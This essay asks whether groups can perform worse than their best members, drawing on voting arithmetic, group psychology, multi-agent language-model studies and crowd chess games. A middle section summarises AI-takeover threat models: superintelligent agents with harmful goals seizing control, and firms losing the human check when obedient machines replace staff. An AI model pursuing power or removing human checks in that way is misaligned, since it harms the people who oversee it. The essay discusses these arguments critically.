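# Can an organisation be less intelligent than its members?

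## What it means for a group to be less intelligent than its members

An organisation is a group of people or artificial agents that works towards a common end under shared rules, such as a company, a court, a ministry, a committee or a set of AI programs that split a job among themselves. People build organisations because a group can do things that no single person can, but a group sometimes reaches a worse answer than one of its members would have reached alone. The mathematics of this problem dates back to 1785, psychologists began running experiments on it around 1900, and computer scientists now encounter it in teams of AI models.

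A *collective* is any group of agents, human or artificial, that produces a joint answer, decision or product. Calling a collective less intelligent than its members can mean three things. The collective may perform worse, as when a hiring committee picks a weaker candidate than its shrewdest member would have picked. It may know less about itself than a person would, as when a manager approves a part that an engineer in the next building has recorded as faulty. *Collective self-knowledge* is an organisation's ability to find and act on what its members and files already contain. Finally, the collective may pursue less consistent goals, as when a sales department cuts prices to win customers while the factory cuts output. *Coherence* is how well an agent's behaviour fits one consistent set of goals. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. For example, a firm can make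 excellent cars even if nobody in it can find a memo from two years ago, and a committee with perfectly consistent goals can be wrong about most things.

Intelligence here means performance over a range of tasks. On this definition a group needs no mind of its own to be intelligent, and one bad decision does not make it stupid. Whether it is less intelligent than its members depends partly on which tasks are included. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists cases where the group clearly outperforms any one member: ten therapists see ten times as many patients as one, and a hospital treats more kinds of illness than any person who works there. (Whether such advantages make a large corporation superintelligent is a separate dispute.) It is harder to tell whether the group does better on tasks that one member could also attempt alone, such as answering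 a question, estimating a quantity or choosing between options.

### Three baselines

The claim that a group does worse than its members is incomplete unless it specifies which members. The textbook chapter *Group Performance and Leadership* (Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck, 2012) gives a hypothetical example in which individuals pull an average weight of 100 kg and groups of four pull 105 kg. The groups do better than the average individual, but far worse than the 400 kg that four such individuals would pull in total if each worked alone.

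The *average-member baseline* is the mean score of the members working alone. A group that beats only this baseline has achieved *weak synergy*. The *best-member baseline* is the score of the strongest member working alone, and a group that matches or beats it has achieved *strong synergy*, though definitions differ on ties. Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues (2014), in *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together*, require the group to exceed its best member, while Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, also count a tie. The *ideal-pooling baseline* is the score a group would get if it used the right answer whenever at least one member had it. Pappu and colleagues call this "At Least One Correct", and their teams of language models scored below it. Gayle Hill (1982), in *Group Versus Individual Performance*, had already sorted several decades of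 experiments by whether they compared the group with an individual, with its most competent member or with its members' pooled answers.

Whether a group counts as less intelligent than its members can depend on whether it is compared with its average member or its best one. Meslec and colleagues asked 146 Romanian students to imagine a plane crash in northern Canada and rank twelve items by their value for survival, first alone and then in 48 groups of about three. Scores measured closeness to an expert ranking. On average, the groups scored 0.21 points below their average member, a negligible difference given how widely the groups varied, and 5.50 points below their best. The researchers had encouraged 25 of the groups to find their best member and build on that person's ranking, but those groups still scored 4.88 points below their best member.

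Some of the gap between a group and its best member is luck. The "best member" of a group of three is whoever scored highest on the day, and even among three equally skilled people somebody comes top. The group then loses to a person nobody could have picked beforehand. The problem is worst on a single yes-or-no question, where the best member is anyone who got it right, so the best-member baseline is the same as the ideal-pooling baseline. Long tests with a stable ranking of members largely avoid this.

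In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) had five different language models answer questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, and counted the most common answer as the team's. The team got 83.2% right, 22 points above its members' average of 61.0%, so it showed weak synergy. Its strongest member got 86.8% alone and beat the team in all ten random splits of the questions.

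### The arithmetic of a majority vote

An *aggregation rule* is the procedure that turns members' views into one result: a vote, a discussion, a formula. Majority voting is the easiest to calculate. Suppose five members face a yes-or-no question, each is right with probability p, and nobody's error makes anyone else's more likely. The vote comes out right if three, four or all five members are right, which has probability

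10p³(1−p)² + 5p⁴(1−p) + p⁵.

A group of five can decide by majority vote, with each member judging independently. If each member is right 70% of the time, the probabilities that exactly three, four or five of them are right are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168. The majority is therefore right 83.7% of the time, more often than any single member. If each member is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers the group's accuracy to 31.7%.

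Suppose an expert who is right 90% of the time replaces one of the five, and the other four are each right 55% of the time. The vote is correct if the expert and at least two others are right, or if the expert is wrong and at least three others are right. The probability of a correct vote is 0.9 × 0.759 + 0.1 × 0.391, or 72.2%.

| Five members | Average member | Best member | Majority vote | Ideal pooling |
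|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 70% | 70% | 70% | 83.7% | 99.8% |
| All at 40% | 40% | 40% | 31.7% | 92.2% |
| One at 90%, four at 55% | 62% | 90% | 72.2% | 99.6% |

The group with the expert scores ten points above its average member but 18 points below its best. On about 22% of questions the expert is right but outvoted, and on about 4% the expert is wrong and the others outvote them with the right answer. The group therefore loses more than it gains by overruling the expert, even though nobody in it is foolish, lazy or dishonest.

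Weighting the votes would fix this. Fortuna and Bertalanič cite a 1982 result by Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush that equal votes are not the best rule when members differ in competence. If members vote independently, each vote should be weighted by the logarithm of that member's odds of being correct, ln(p/(1−p)). The expert gets a weight of 2.20 and each of the other four gets 0.20, so the four together have 0.80 and can never outvote the expert. The group is then correct 90% of the time, but somebody has to know who the expert is to set the weights.

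### Condorcet's jury theorem and shared errors

The hopeful case in the table, where five members at 70% reach 83.7%, is an instance of a theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet. If voters are right or wrong independently of one another, and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the voters to repeated tosses of one coin biased towards the truth, where more tosses make it more likely that most land on the correct side. A hundred and one voters who are each right only 55% of the time reach about 84% together. If each voter's probability of being right is below one half, the majority is less likely to be right as the group grows, and a large enough group is almost certainly wrong.

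The assumption that voters err independently is weak. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but it does not make their errors independent, because the same causes act on all of them. Economists learned from the same textbooks, for example, and jurors hear the same witness. If the witness lies well, many jurors go wrong at once.

A small change to the example shows how shared evidence can limit a group's accuracy. Each member is still right 70% of the time overall, but the shared evidence now points the right way on five questions out of six and misleads on the sixth. Members are each right 80% of the time on the first kind of question and 20% on the second. A majority vote of five is then right 79.5% of the time. Adding members raises this to at most 83.3%, because a very large group gets the misleading questions wrong and the rest right. A million voters who share this evidence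 therefore do slightly worse than five voters with independent errors. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved the general version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia sets out: as the group grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the shared facts favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side.

Statisticians often express the effect of correlated errors as an effective number of voters. If N voters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as N/(1 + (N−1)ρ) independent voters, a figure that never exceeds 1/ρ however large the group. Fortuna and Bertalanič measured a correlation of 0.37 among five different models, which makes them equivalent to about two independent voters. Copies of one model tend to share errors, as colleagues who all went to the same school do, but to a greater degree. Thirty copies were equivalent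 to between 1.07 and 1.53 independent voters.

Differences in ability can also make a group less accurate. The theorem assumes that each new member is as good as the existing ones, and when that isn't true, adding members can make the group worse. In the table, an expert deciding alone is right 90% of the time, but when four weaker colleagues also vote, the group is right only 72.2% of the time.

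### Process loss and the kind of task

Voting is only one way groups waste their members' abilities. In the 1960s and 1970s, the social psychologist Ivan Steiner proposed that a group's actual productivity equals its potential productivity, meaning what it could achieve with its members' abilities, minus what he called *process losses*. In *Why Teams Don't Work*, J. Richard Hackman recalls his surprise, when Steiner wrote this equation on the board in a course, that it had only a minus sign. Hackman and Charles Morris later published a version that adds process gains.

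Groups lose performance through poor coordination or weak motivation. In brainstorming, the problem is coordination. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck explain that people who think up ideas in separate rooms nearly always produce more ideas in total than the same number of people talking together, mainly because only one person in a meeting can speak at a time. Members may also be less motivated to work hard when nobody can tell who did what.

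How a group's potential compares with its best member depends on how the task combines individual efforts, and here Steiner distinguished several types.

In an *additive* task, such as a team pulling on a rope, the members' outputs add up. The group should easily beat its best member, and it usually does, even when it loses much of its potential output. *The Ringelmann Effect* (Ingham, Levinger and colleagues, 1974) recounts Max Ringelmann's rope-pulling experiments, in which members of groups of eight pulled at only 49% of their average ability. Eight people at 49% still pull almost four times as hard as one, so a large process loss does not by itself make a group worse than its members.

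A *conjunctive* task needs every member to succeed, so a roped party of climbers moves at the pace of the slowest. The group can do no better than its weakest member, so it will fall below its best member however well everyone cooperates. If a task needs five people and each independently succeeds 90% of the time, the group succeeds 59% of the time. Much organisational work has this form, since one unsigned approval or one broken step can stop a project. Dividing the labour helps, as when the best climbers go first over the hard passages and fix ropes for the rest.

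In a *disjunctive* task the group must settle on one of its members' proposals, as when a team solves a puzzle. One member with the solution is enough, provided the others recognise it. On any one problem, the group's potential therefore equals its best member's performance. Over many problems with different solvers, it rises to the ideal-pooling baseline. Any shortfall is a process loss, and such losses are common. In a 1954 study by the psychologist Paul Torrance, which Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck describe, three-man US Air Force crews worked on a problem together. About one crew in ten failed to adopt the right answer when the pilot, who had the highest status, had found it beforehand, compared with a third of crews when the gunner, who had the lowest status, had found it.

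In a *compensatory* task, the group averages its members' estimates so that their errors cancel. Francis Galton found, for example, that the median guess of an ox's weight at a livestock fair came within 0.8% of the truth. According to the University of Oregon lecture notes *Task performance*, the group should usually do better than most of its members. It may still do worse than its best member. If one person's estimates typically miss by 1 kg and four others' by 4 kg, and the errors are independent, the plain average misses by about 1.6 kg. A group therefore normally does worse than its best member when that member is far more accurate than the rest, or when all the members err in the same direction, so that their errors cancel little.

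Fortuna and Bertalanič show that whether a team does worse than its best member depends on the type of task as well as on the members. They put together five small language models from different developers. On questions with a definite answer, which the team settled by vote, it got 39.8% right, 2.5 percentage points below its best member. On rough numerical estimates, which the team averaged, it did better than its best member, with a typical error of 1.45 orders of magnitude against 1.80.

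Steiner's types are only a rough guide, however. In *The Task Space*, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 1,231 people do 20 tasks, alone or in groups of three or six. Depending on the task and its difficulty, groups performed anywhere from three times worse than the best individual to 60% better. Describing each task by 24 features predicted these results better than the older typologies did. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Do Teams Outperform Individuals* reports that team performance depended largely on whether members could check an answer. Teams did well at building words from letters and badly at writing and choosing an advertising slogan. A 1938 experiment by Robert Thorndike, one of several that AI Impacts collects, fits this finding. Groups did better than individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them.

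## The dispute over whether corporations are superintelligent

People who write about advanced AI have argued since at least 2012 over whether large companies are already superintelligent. They define a *superintelligence* as an agent that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, and they worry that such an agent might pursue a goal that leaves out most of what people value. The usual example is the *paperclip maximiser*, an imaginary AI that turns everything within reach, people included, into paperclips. A corporation seems similar because it can do things that no employee can do, and economists usually model it as pursuing profit. How similar it is depends a good deal on how well corporations actually pursue profit.

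### The firm as an alien agent

An early version of the argument appeared in *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* (2012), a post by the user sbenthall on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI. The post counts an organisation's computers as part of it, along with its people. Economists describe organisations by their preferences, and organisations have a great deal of power to satisfy them. They also work to increase their own intelligence by hiring analysts, buying software and funding AI research. The post reasons that if highly intelligent agents with inhuman goals are dangerous, people should worry about any existing organisation whose motives are sufficiently unlike a human's.

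Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran an AI risk research group called the Singularity Institute, had objected in conversation that organisations are not versatile enough. He used "superhuman intelligence" to mean an agent at least as good as humans at just about every skill, including composing music and proving theorems, and no organisation meets that standard. He added that each brain in an organisation has to fit inside a skull, while an AI could be the size of a warehouse. sbenthall answered that only the skills relevant to an agent's goals should count, and that many organisations already have warehouses full of computers.

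Counting only the relevant skills makes the claim easier to defend but also weaker, since a pocket calculator has every skill its purpose requires. A company's relevant skills include choosing a strategy. The natural comparison there is with the company's best strategist, and the post has no evidence about how the two compare. A commenter raised a different problem, that organisations suffer severe diminishing returns as they grow, and received the reply "Yet they rule the world anyway."

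Other writers used the comparison for social criticism. Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* suggests that for a long time pursuing profit was close to, but not the same as, improving human lives, and that companies then became able to reshape the planet to suit themselves. Boing Boing (2017) reported a talk in Leipzig by the novelist Charlie Stross, who called corporations "slow AIs" built to optimise one kind of growth above any moral consideration. Stross and Ted Chiang, another science fiction writer, suspected that technology billionaires who fear runaway AI are projecting onto computers what they know of their own businesses.

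The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He accepted that corporations and future AI systems are both non-human optimisers and will resemble each other in some ways, but denied that this gives any reason to dismiss fears about AI. He pointed out that fusion power plants would resemble stars, and nobody concludes from this that fusion power is impossible. Several of his readers objected that Chiang was writing about capitalism and had used AI only to introduce the subject, which seems a fair complaint.

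Alexander's example of a non-human optimiser is Facebook. Its staff all know that people enjoy spending time with their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on this. A company could be extremely good at selling advertisements and still ignore what its users care about, so evidence that corporations do harm is not evidence about how intelligent they are.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

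The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the dispute a better vocabulary in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, summarised them that year in *Superintelligence 5*, notes for an online reading group. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, only much faster. A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that humans cannot in practice do at all, somewhat as humans can do work that other animals cannot. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects, and adding more of them or organising them better can improve it.

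Companies come closest to collective superintelligence, but they do not meet Bostrom's definition of it. *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, a reader's notes on Bostrom's book, quotes his requirement that the system's performance across many very general domains "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". Existing companies are current cognitive systems, so none can qualify. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI risk, still calls them strong examples of collective intelligence. A company can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, but it cannot write an operating system in one minute, however many people it hires. Ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent general relativity, though this is a thought experiment and historians might disagree.

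Companies can even be slower than the people in them. Grace's notes give the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target store. An employee can step in as quickly as any individual could, but that response involves no new thinking by the company. The company did its thinking earlier, perhaps over months or years, when it set up the procedures and incentives that put the employee there.

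Adding people improves a group's best idea, but slowly. Suppose the quality of one person's plan is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, everyone thinks independently, and the group always recognises the best plan. The best of ten plans then averages about 115, the best of a hundred 125, the best of a thousand 132 and the best of a million 149. One person working alone would reach 132 less than once in a thousand attempts, so the company of a thousand is far above its average-member baseline. But it never has an idea that none of its members could have had. Its real advantage is also smaller than these figures suggest, because colleagues often think alike and a group may pass over its best plan, as some of Torrance's air crews did.

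### Yudkowsky's comparison of firms with superintelligences

The most detailed case against calling corporations superintelligent is Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. He goes through a list of properties that an advanced agent might have and considers whether corporations have each one.

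He first grants that corporations are strongly superhuman at work that many people can do in parallel. Boeing can probably design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. Different people can work on the wings, engines, wiring and cabin, as long as somebody keeps the parts compatible.

Work that does not divide in this way gives the company much less of an advantage. Yudkowsky imagines a company the size of Microsoft trying to play the board game Go in 2010, before computers had mastered it. The company could let its strongest player choose the moves, but it would probably not play much above that player's level, and so would lose to the world champion. He also cites Garry Kasparov's victory over a worldwide team of chess players who voted on their moves.

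A company also doesn't think any faster than its staff. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, states that if a share s of a job has to happen in sequence, n workers can finish it at most 1/(s + (1−s)/n) times as fast as one. If s is a tenth, a thousand workers are at most 9.9 times as fast as one, and no number of workers can be more than ten times as fast.

Corporations inherit most human abilities from their members. They can reason about many subjects, plan, understand people and deceive them. They also inherit human limits. Some person has to think of each plan a company makes, so rivals and regulators can usually understand it and often see it coming. A company also cannot improve its members' brains, and Yudkowsky remarks that attempts at something similar tend to bog it down in bureaucracy.

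His sharpest test is *efficiency*, a term he borrows from the economics of markets. An agent is *epistemically efficient* relative to an observer if the observer cannot predict which way its estimates will be wrong. The prices of heavily traded shares come close to this. They are often wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably say beforehand whether they are too high or too low. An agent is *instrumentally efficient* relative to an observer if the observer cannot think of a better way for it to reach its own goals. A strong chess program is instrumentally efficient relative to an ordinary player, so if it makes a move that looks silly, the player should conclude that they have missed something.

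When a company announces a strategy that looks foolish, nobody assumes it must be wise. It may well be foolish, and an outsider may be able to say what would have worked better. The company's shares can still be efficiently priced, because the price takes its mistakes into account. Investors who expect a bad merger can sell their shares, but this does not stop the merger.

Yudkowsky thinks that companies could fix part of this but mostly don't bother. In an internal *prediction market*, employees bet on questions such as whether a product will ship by June. If the price implies a 90% chance but an engineer knows that the product is late, she can profit by betting against it, and the price then reflects knowledge that might never have reached a manager. Yet according to the Arbital article, extremely few companies run such markets, perhaps because the results embarrass overconfident managers.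 The criticism assumes that the markets would be worth running, which the article does not show. Prediction markets work best for events that happen soon and that everyone can check. No comparable method exists for combining many people's judgement into a good strategy, partly because nobody finds out how the rejected strategies would have turned out.

Yudkowsky concludes that corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and that companies are usually "strategically dumber than their smartest employee", which puts them below the best-member baseline from the previous section. He adds that they often seem dumber than their chief executives.

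This claim is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The Go match is imaginary, and Kasparov's is only one game. Efficiency is such a demanding standard that individual humans fail it too, so failing it shows that companies are not superintelligences, but not that they are less intelligent than their members. Hindsight also makes the smartest employee look smarter, as it does the best member of a small group. In a company of 50,000 people, somebody will have opposed almost any decision that later turned out badly. Economists have better evidence on a narrower point, having measured how far the prices of an airline and some retail chains are from the most profitable ones.

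### Whether the case for AI catastrophe proves too much

Grace (2022) used corporations for a different purpose. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, she set out the usual argument that advanced AI threatens human existence: superhuman AI systems are likely to pursue goals, those goals are likely to be very bad by human standards, and such systems would be able to take control of the future. She then rewrote the argument with "corporation" in place of "AI system". In her version, corporations act in a goal-directed way, and competition rewards them for it. Nobody knows how to give them exactly the goals that humanity would want. They can do things far beyond any individual, and they seek power. A few details about how engineers train AI do not carry over, but Grace thinks the argument doesn't need them.

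The conclusion of the rewritten argument is that corporations will probably ruin the future, which few people believe. Grace takes this as a sign that the original argument is missing something. She expects her opponents to answer that corporations consist of humans who can rein them in, or that they are not smart enough, or not coherent enough. She responds that the argument about AI should then include these conditions and show that AI systems will not meet them. She still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

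Coherence matters here because of a distinction she draws earlier in the essay. A perfectly coherent agent takes every opportunity to advance its goal. A "pseudo-agent" pushes towards a goal in many situations without searching for every possible way to reach it. Grace imagines AI systems that behave like somebody trying to make Walmart profitable: they plan and forecast, but they do not develop nanotechnology to manipulate everyone's brains. Most real companies seem to be like this. (One survey has asked people to rank institutions by how coherent and how intelligent they are.)

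The Arbital article attributes this behaviour to the separate interests of the people in a company. An executive, for example, may pass up a profitable course for fear of personal legal liability. Yudkowsky's extreme example is murdering a rival company's chief executive. Even if the murder benefited the company, most of the gain would go to people who had not risked prison.

A company's employees may also refuse to carry out its plans. Yudkowsky writes that tobacco companies have at times acted like psychopaths towards the outside world, but that their staff might still balk at being turned into paperclips. This check can be weak, though, since tobacco employees kept making and selling a product that killed customers. Employees are presumably most likely to refuse when they would be harmed themselves.

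Another reply, from Jenner and Treutlein (2022) in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, is that corporations have no clear way to become more powerful than humanity. Each employs a small part of the world's population, and its members only partly share its goals and find it very hard to coordinate. Jenner and Treutlein expect people to keep building more capable AI systems until some can overpower humanity, and they see no similar path for groups of humans.

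Governments are a harder test of Grace's argument than companies are. The governments of the United States and China are far more powerful than any firm, and governments have built nuclear arsenals and come close to using them. Some have seized enormous power and brought disaster on millions of people. Companies have a milder record partly because no government would let them keep nuclear weapons. A fair comparison therefore has to include the largest human organisations, whose record is much less reassuring. That record does not simply vindicate the argument about AI either, because no government has ever ruled everyone or lasted forever.

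### Which replies depend on incompetence

Suppose a company kept its present staff but always chose the most profitable available course. The reply that companies are not smart enough would no longer apply. The reply about conflicting interests would be much weaker, because a company that designed pay and supervision perfectly would give its executives little reason to depart from its goal. An executive who avoids a profitable risk may be acting sensibly, and the company falls short only because of how it set her incentives. If limited intelligence and conflicting interests were the only things that made companies safe, every improvement in management would make them more dangerous.

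Even a brilliantly run company needs people to carry out its plans, and they can refuse. That check would disappear if the company replaced them with machines that always obey, even if its decisions got no better. Jenner and Treutlein's point about size also holds, since a perfectly coordinated company of 100,000 people is still a tiny part of humanity. Rivals and governments would still put pressure on the company, as long as they improve at about the same rate and no company gets far ahead.

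Companies could be very competent and fairly safe, or badly run and dangerous, so their failure to take over the world is weak evidence that they are less intelligent than their members.

### Evans, Holme and collective stupidity

More recently, the comparison has moved from single companies to whole societies of AI agents. In their *Science* essay *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) reject the idea of superintelligence as one enormous mind. They argue that intelligence has always been social, and that its earlier leaps came from new forms of organisation such as language, writing, law and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounting system did for the economy, and they call the system functionally more intelligent than he was. They expect the next leap to come from billions of humans working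 with even more AI agents.

Some of their evidence comes from inside individual AI models. In an earlier study, they and their colleagues found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 don't just reason for longer, but also produce text that resembles a conversation in which several speakers with different views question and correct one another. They amplified this style to test whether it helps, and report that it accounts for the models' advantage on hard problems. The style appeared when developers rewarded the models only for accuracy, without training them to reason this way.

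The result supports the idea that disagreement helps reasoning, but it is weaker evidence about organisations. The voices in one model's reasoning share a single record of everything said so far, and none of them has a budget or a career to protect, so many of the ways companies fail cannot occur there. The scribe is also an imperfect comparison. The accounts did a job that he could not have done alone, just as Boeing does work that its engineers could not do alone, but this does not show that Sumerian officials made better decisions together than the wisest of them would have made.

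Evans and colleagues do recognise that organisation matters. They note that social scientists have spent a century studying how team size, hierarchy and conflict affect groups, and that AI researchers have used almost none of this work. They also want AI agents to have their own institutions. A court works because the roles of judge, attorney and jury are well defined, whoever fills them. Evans and colleagues think large populations of agents will need similar roles, with some agents checking others.

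In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, the network scientist Petter Holme (2026) calls his reply to the essay "friendly chatter", but he raises a serious objection. Groups have mechanisms of collective stupidity as well as collective intelligence, and nobody knows which will prevail among AI agents. Perhaps a surplus of collective intelligence brought humanity to its present state of knowledge, and the two forces now roughly cancel out. If so, societies of AI agents that work like human societies would get stuck at about the same point. Holme doesn't claim to know this, but he would like researchers to find out before they build on the opposite assumption.

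Holme cites the diminishing returns of academic science as a sign that collective intelligence does not scale. Readers of Grace's notes had argued over the same trend in 2014, when Phil Goetz reported in the comments on *Superintelligence 5* that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He counted advances from four published lists, but guessed the growth in the number of scientists from the growth in journals. He blamed organisation, arguing that the scientific community cannot absorb most of what its members produce.

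Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One of them had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. In the first experiments, researchers only had to make a flake, attach wires and take measurements. A few years later, a publishable experiment required stacking several perfectly clean layers in exact positions and wiring them together without a short circuit. Output per scientist would fall in such a field even if its members cooperated perfectly, so the decline alone cannot show that scientists have become collectively stupid.

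Holme also doubts that comparisons with human society will remain useful. Today's AI agents are modelled on humans, but commercial pressure may soon make them very different. If it does, the record of human organisations will be a poor basis for either optimism or pessimism about what groups of agents can achieve.

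## Chess champions against the voting public

Yudkowsky's argument about strategy includes only one real contest, a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, the world's highest-rated player, beat a crowd that voted on its moves over the internet. In similar games since then, Viswanathan Anand, a five-time world champion, beat nearly 70,000 people in 2024, but Magnus Carlsen, the world number one, drew against more than 143,000 in 2025. Chess is a good test of a crowd because the crowd has to settle on one move at a time, and computers can often establish afterwards whether that move was a mistake.

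### How the crowds chose their moves

In all three games the champion played White and the crowd played Black by plurality vote. The crowd played the move with the most votes, even if most people had voted for other moves.

Microsoft hosted the Kasparov game. Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten internet voters in 1996, so Microsoft hired four strong players aged 14 to 19 as coaches to avoid another rout. Each recommended a move and explained it, and voters could argue about the choices on a bulletin board. Microsoft (1999) said the crowd had 24 hours to vote, but *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999) describes a timetable that left them 18, from three in the afternoon until nine the next morning.

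The website Chess.com organised the two later games. Anand's opponents had four coaches, who supplied analysis and commentary (Pinhata, *Chess.com Community And Viswanathan Anand Breaks Record In The Largest Chess Game*). They found a good new move in the opening, but Green, in *Anand Dominates World In Historic Game*, calls Anand's win convincing. Under the rules in Chess.com's *Announcing: Magnus Carlsen vs. The World Match*, each vote lasted 24 hours, nobody had to vote on every move, and the coaches posted their advice in a comment section below the board. The Carlsen game was Freestyle chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row so that memorised openings are of little use. Chess.com expected Carlsen to win "by a wide margin".

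| | Kasparov, 1999 | Anand, 2024 | Carlsen, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the crowd | over 50,000 | 68,969 | over 143,000 |
| Moves | 62 | 24 | 32 |
| Duration | four months | 29 days | 46 days |
| Average time for a move by each side | 48 hours | 29 hours | 35 hours |
| Coaches | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Result | Kasparov won | Anand won | draw |

Far fewer people voted on each move than took part in the games. In *The Kasparov-World Match*, Marko and Haworth (1999) put the number of voters in the Kasparov game at about 5,000 a move. They estimate that 90 to 95% of voters saw only the coaches' recommendations, while 10 to 20 regulars on the bulletin board did most of the serious unofficial analysis. The Carlsen game drew 508,000 votes in total, an average of about 16,000 a move, or one participant in nine.

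### Irina Krush and the 1999 crowd

The most influential coach was Irina Krush, the 15-year-old US women's champion. She had found a new tenth move for Black, 10...Qe6, which attacked two of Kasparov's pawns and led to Black giving up a rook for a knight and two pawns. Kasparov later called it "a great move, an important contribution to chess".

Krush also had to get people to vote for her idea. She tried it out on her trainers, posted it on the bulletin board and e-mailed another coach, Elisabeth Pähtz, to say she would be proposing it. It won narrowly.

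After that, Krush increasingly collected and tested other people's ideas. The English grandmaster Jonathan Speelman proposed the crowd's fifteenth move. Before the sixteenth, the Russian grandmaster Alexander Khalifman e-mailed her to correct one of her evaluations, and she switched to the move the crowd then played. According to Nielsen's *Kasparov versus the World*, the crowd followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th, even when the other three coaches disagreed with her. The crowd officially chose its moves by plurality vote, but for those 41 moves the process worked much like letting Krush decide.

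Kasparov later claimed that he had really been playing Smart Chess, the company that managed Krush. She rejected this, and the history of the moves mostly supports her, since several important ideas came from elsewhere. But most voters never read the bulletin board and would probably have missed those ideas if she had not passed them on.

The system began to fail at move 51. Bulletin board users had settled on a king move, but a pawn move, 51...b5, narrowly won the vote. Some people then boasted that they had stuffed the ballot. Microsoft replied that this was impossible, so a participant named Martin Sims tried it and by himself produced 5% of the vote for a move that gave away the queen. His test proved that cheating was possible, though not that it had decided move 51. The coaches had disagreed about that move anyway. At move 52 Krush lost the vote again, this time to a move that two other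 coaches and, to some extent, the moderator supported.

Richard Bean, who took part, complained on the website Slashdot that by move 58 only Windows users could vote. An e-mail failure also delayed Krush's advice on that move, and Microsoft did not post it in time. The crowd chose 58...Qe4, which people on the bulletin board already knew would lose quickly. Salon (1999) reported that Krush then resigned as a commentator and that the next vote went to a move that threw away the queen. Microsoft cancelled that vote, blaming ballot-stuffing. Marko and Haworth interpret the vote as the crowd's only way to resign, which suggests that many people were protesting rather than trying to pick a good move.

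The position was already lost before the late e-mail that voters blamed for the defeat. Marko and Haworth identify 54...b4 as the losing move and say 54...Qd5 would have drawn. The crowd played 54...b4 on Krush's recommendation, although the other three coaches had suggested better moves. Étienne Bacrot, the highest-rated coach, had recommended 54...Qd5, and the other two had suggested a different queen move that also draws, according to later computer analysis. The same analysis shows that the crowd's choices at moves 51 and 52 had not lost the game, although ignoring Krush had made the defence harder.

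### The fifth move against Carlsen

The 2025 crowd almost lost a piece on its fifth move. Carlsen had just placed a knight on the same diagonal as his queen, and 35% of the crowd voted to attack it with 5...Bc5, which appeared to pin the knight to the queen. As TarjeiJS explains in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, the knight could still capture on c6 and leave Black a piece down, which would normally decide a game against Carlsen. The move that won the vote, 5...Nxd4, exchanged knights and received only about 700 more votes than 5...Bc5. If turnout was near the game's average, it won with about 39%.

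The bishop move led early in the voting. Dane Mattson, one of the coaches, describes under his username in Fischwitsch's *Magnus Vs. The World Update* how a "massive team discussion effort" rescued the team by persuading enough people to choose the knight exchange instead.

Plurality voting usually protects a crowd from its weaker players, because their mistakes are spread over many moves. Suppose Black has 30 legal moves, a fifth of the voters know the best one, and everyone else picks at random. The best move gets about 23% of the vote and each of the others gets less than 3%, so the crowd plays the best move even though four in five voters picked at random.

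This protection fails when many people make the same mistake. If 30% of the voters fall for one blunder, 20% know the best move and 50% choose at random, the blunder wins by about 32% to 22%. A move like 5...Bc5 is dangerous in this way because it makes an obvious threat, and a player has to look one move further to see what is wrong with it. The voters' errors are then correlated, like those of jurors who hear a convincing liar.

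Plurality voting adds a second problem, because people who reject a blunder can split their votes among several good moves. Anyone who voted for a sound third option on move five did nothing to stop the bishop move. A run-off between the top two moves would have let them vote against it.

A crowd also has to avoid serious mistakes on every move. If it has a 3% chance of making one on each move, it has only a 38% chance of getting through 32 moves without any.

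Mattson's remedy was to look for "anti-candidate moves", which the crowd should rule out before discussing which move to play. The main worry after move five was a pawn advance, ...c5, which would attack Carlsen's queen for one move but permanently weaken Black's pawns. It led the early voting on move eight but lost by just over 600 votes, after the coaches and other members posted analysis, arguments and memes against it. It won on move 12, with more votes than the second and third choices combined, so its opponents could not have stopped it by uniting behind one of those moves.

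The coaches were dismayed, and the crowd became better organised. Members tried to predict Carlsen's next move and agree on a reply before he played, so that they could vote for it early and attract other voters. Before move 14, for instance, they settled on a bishop move unless Carlsen's move ruled it out. He played a move they had not expected, but the bishop move was still sound and won the vote.

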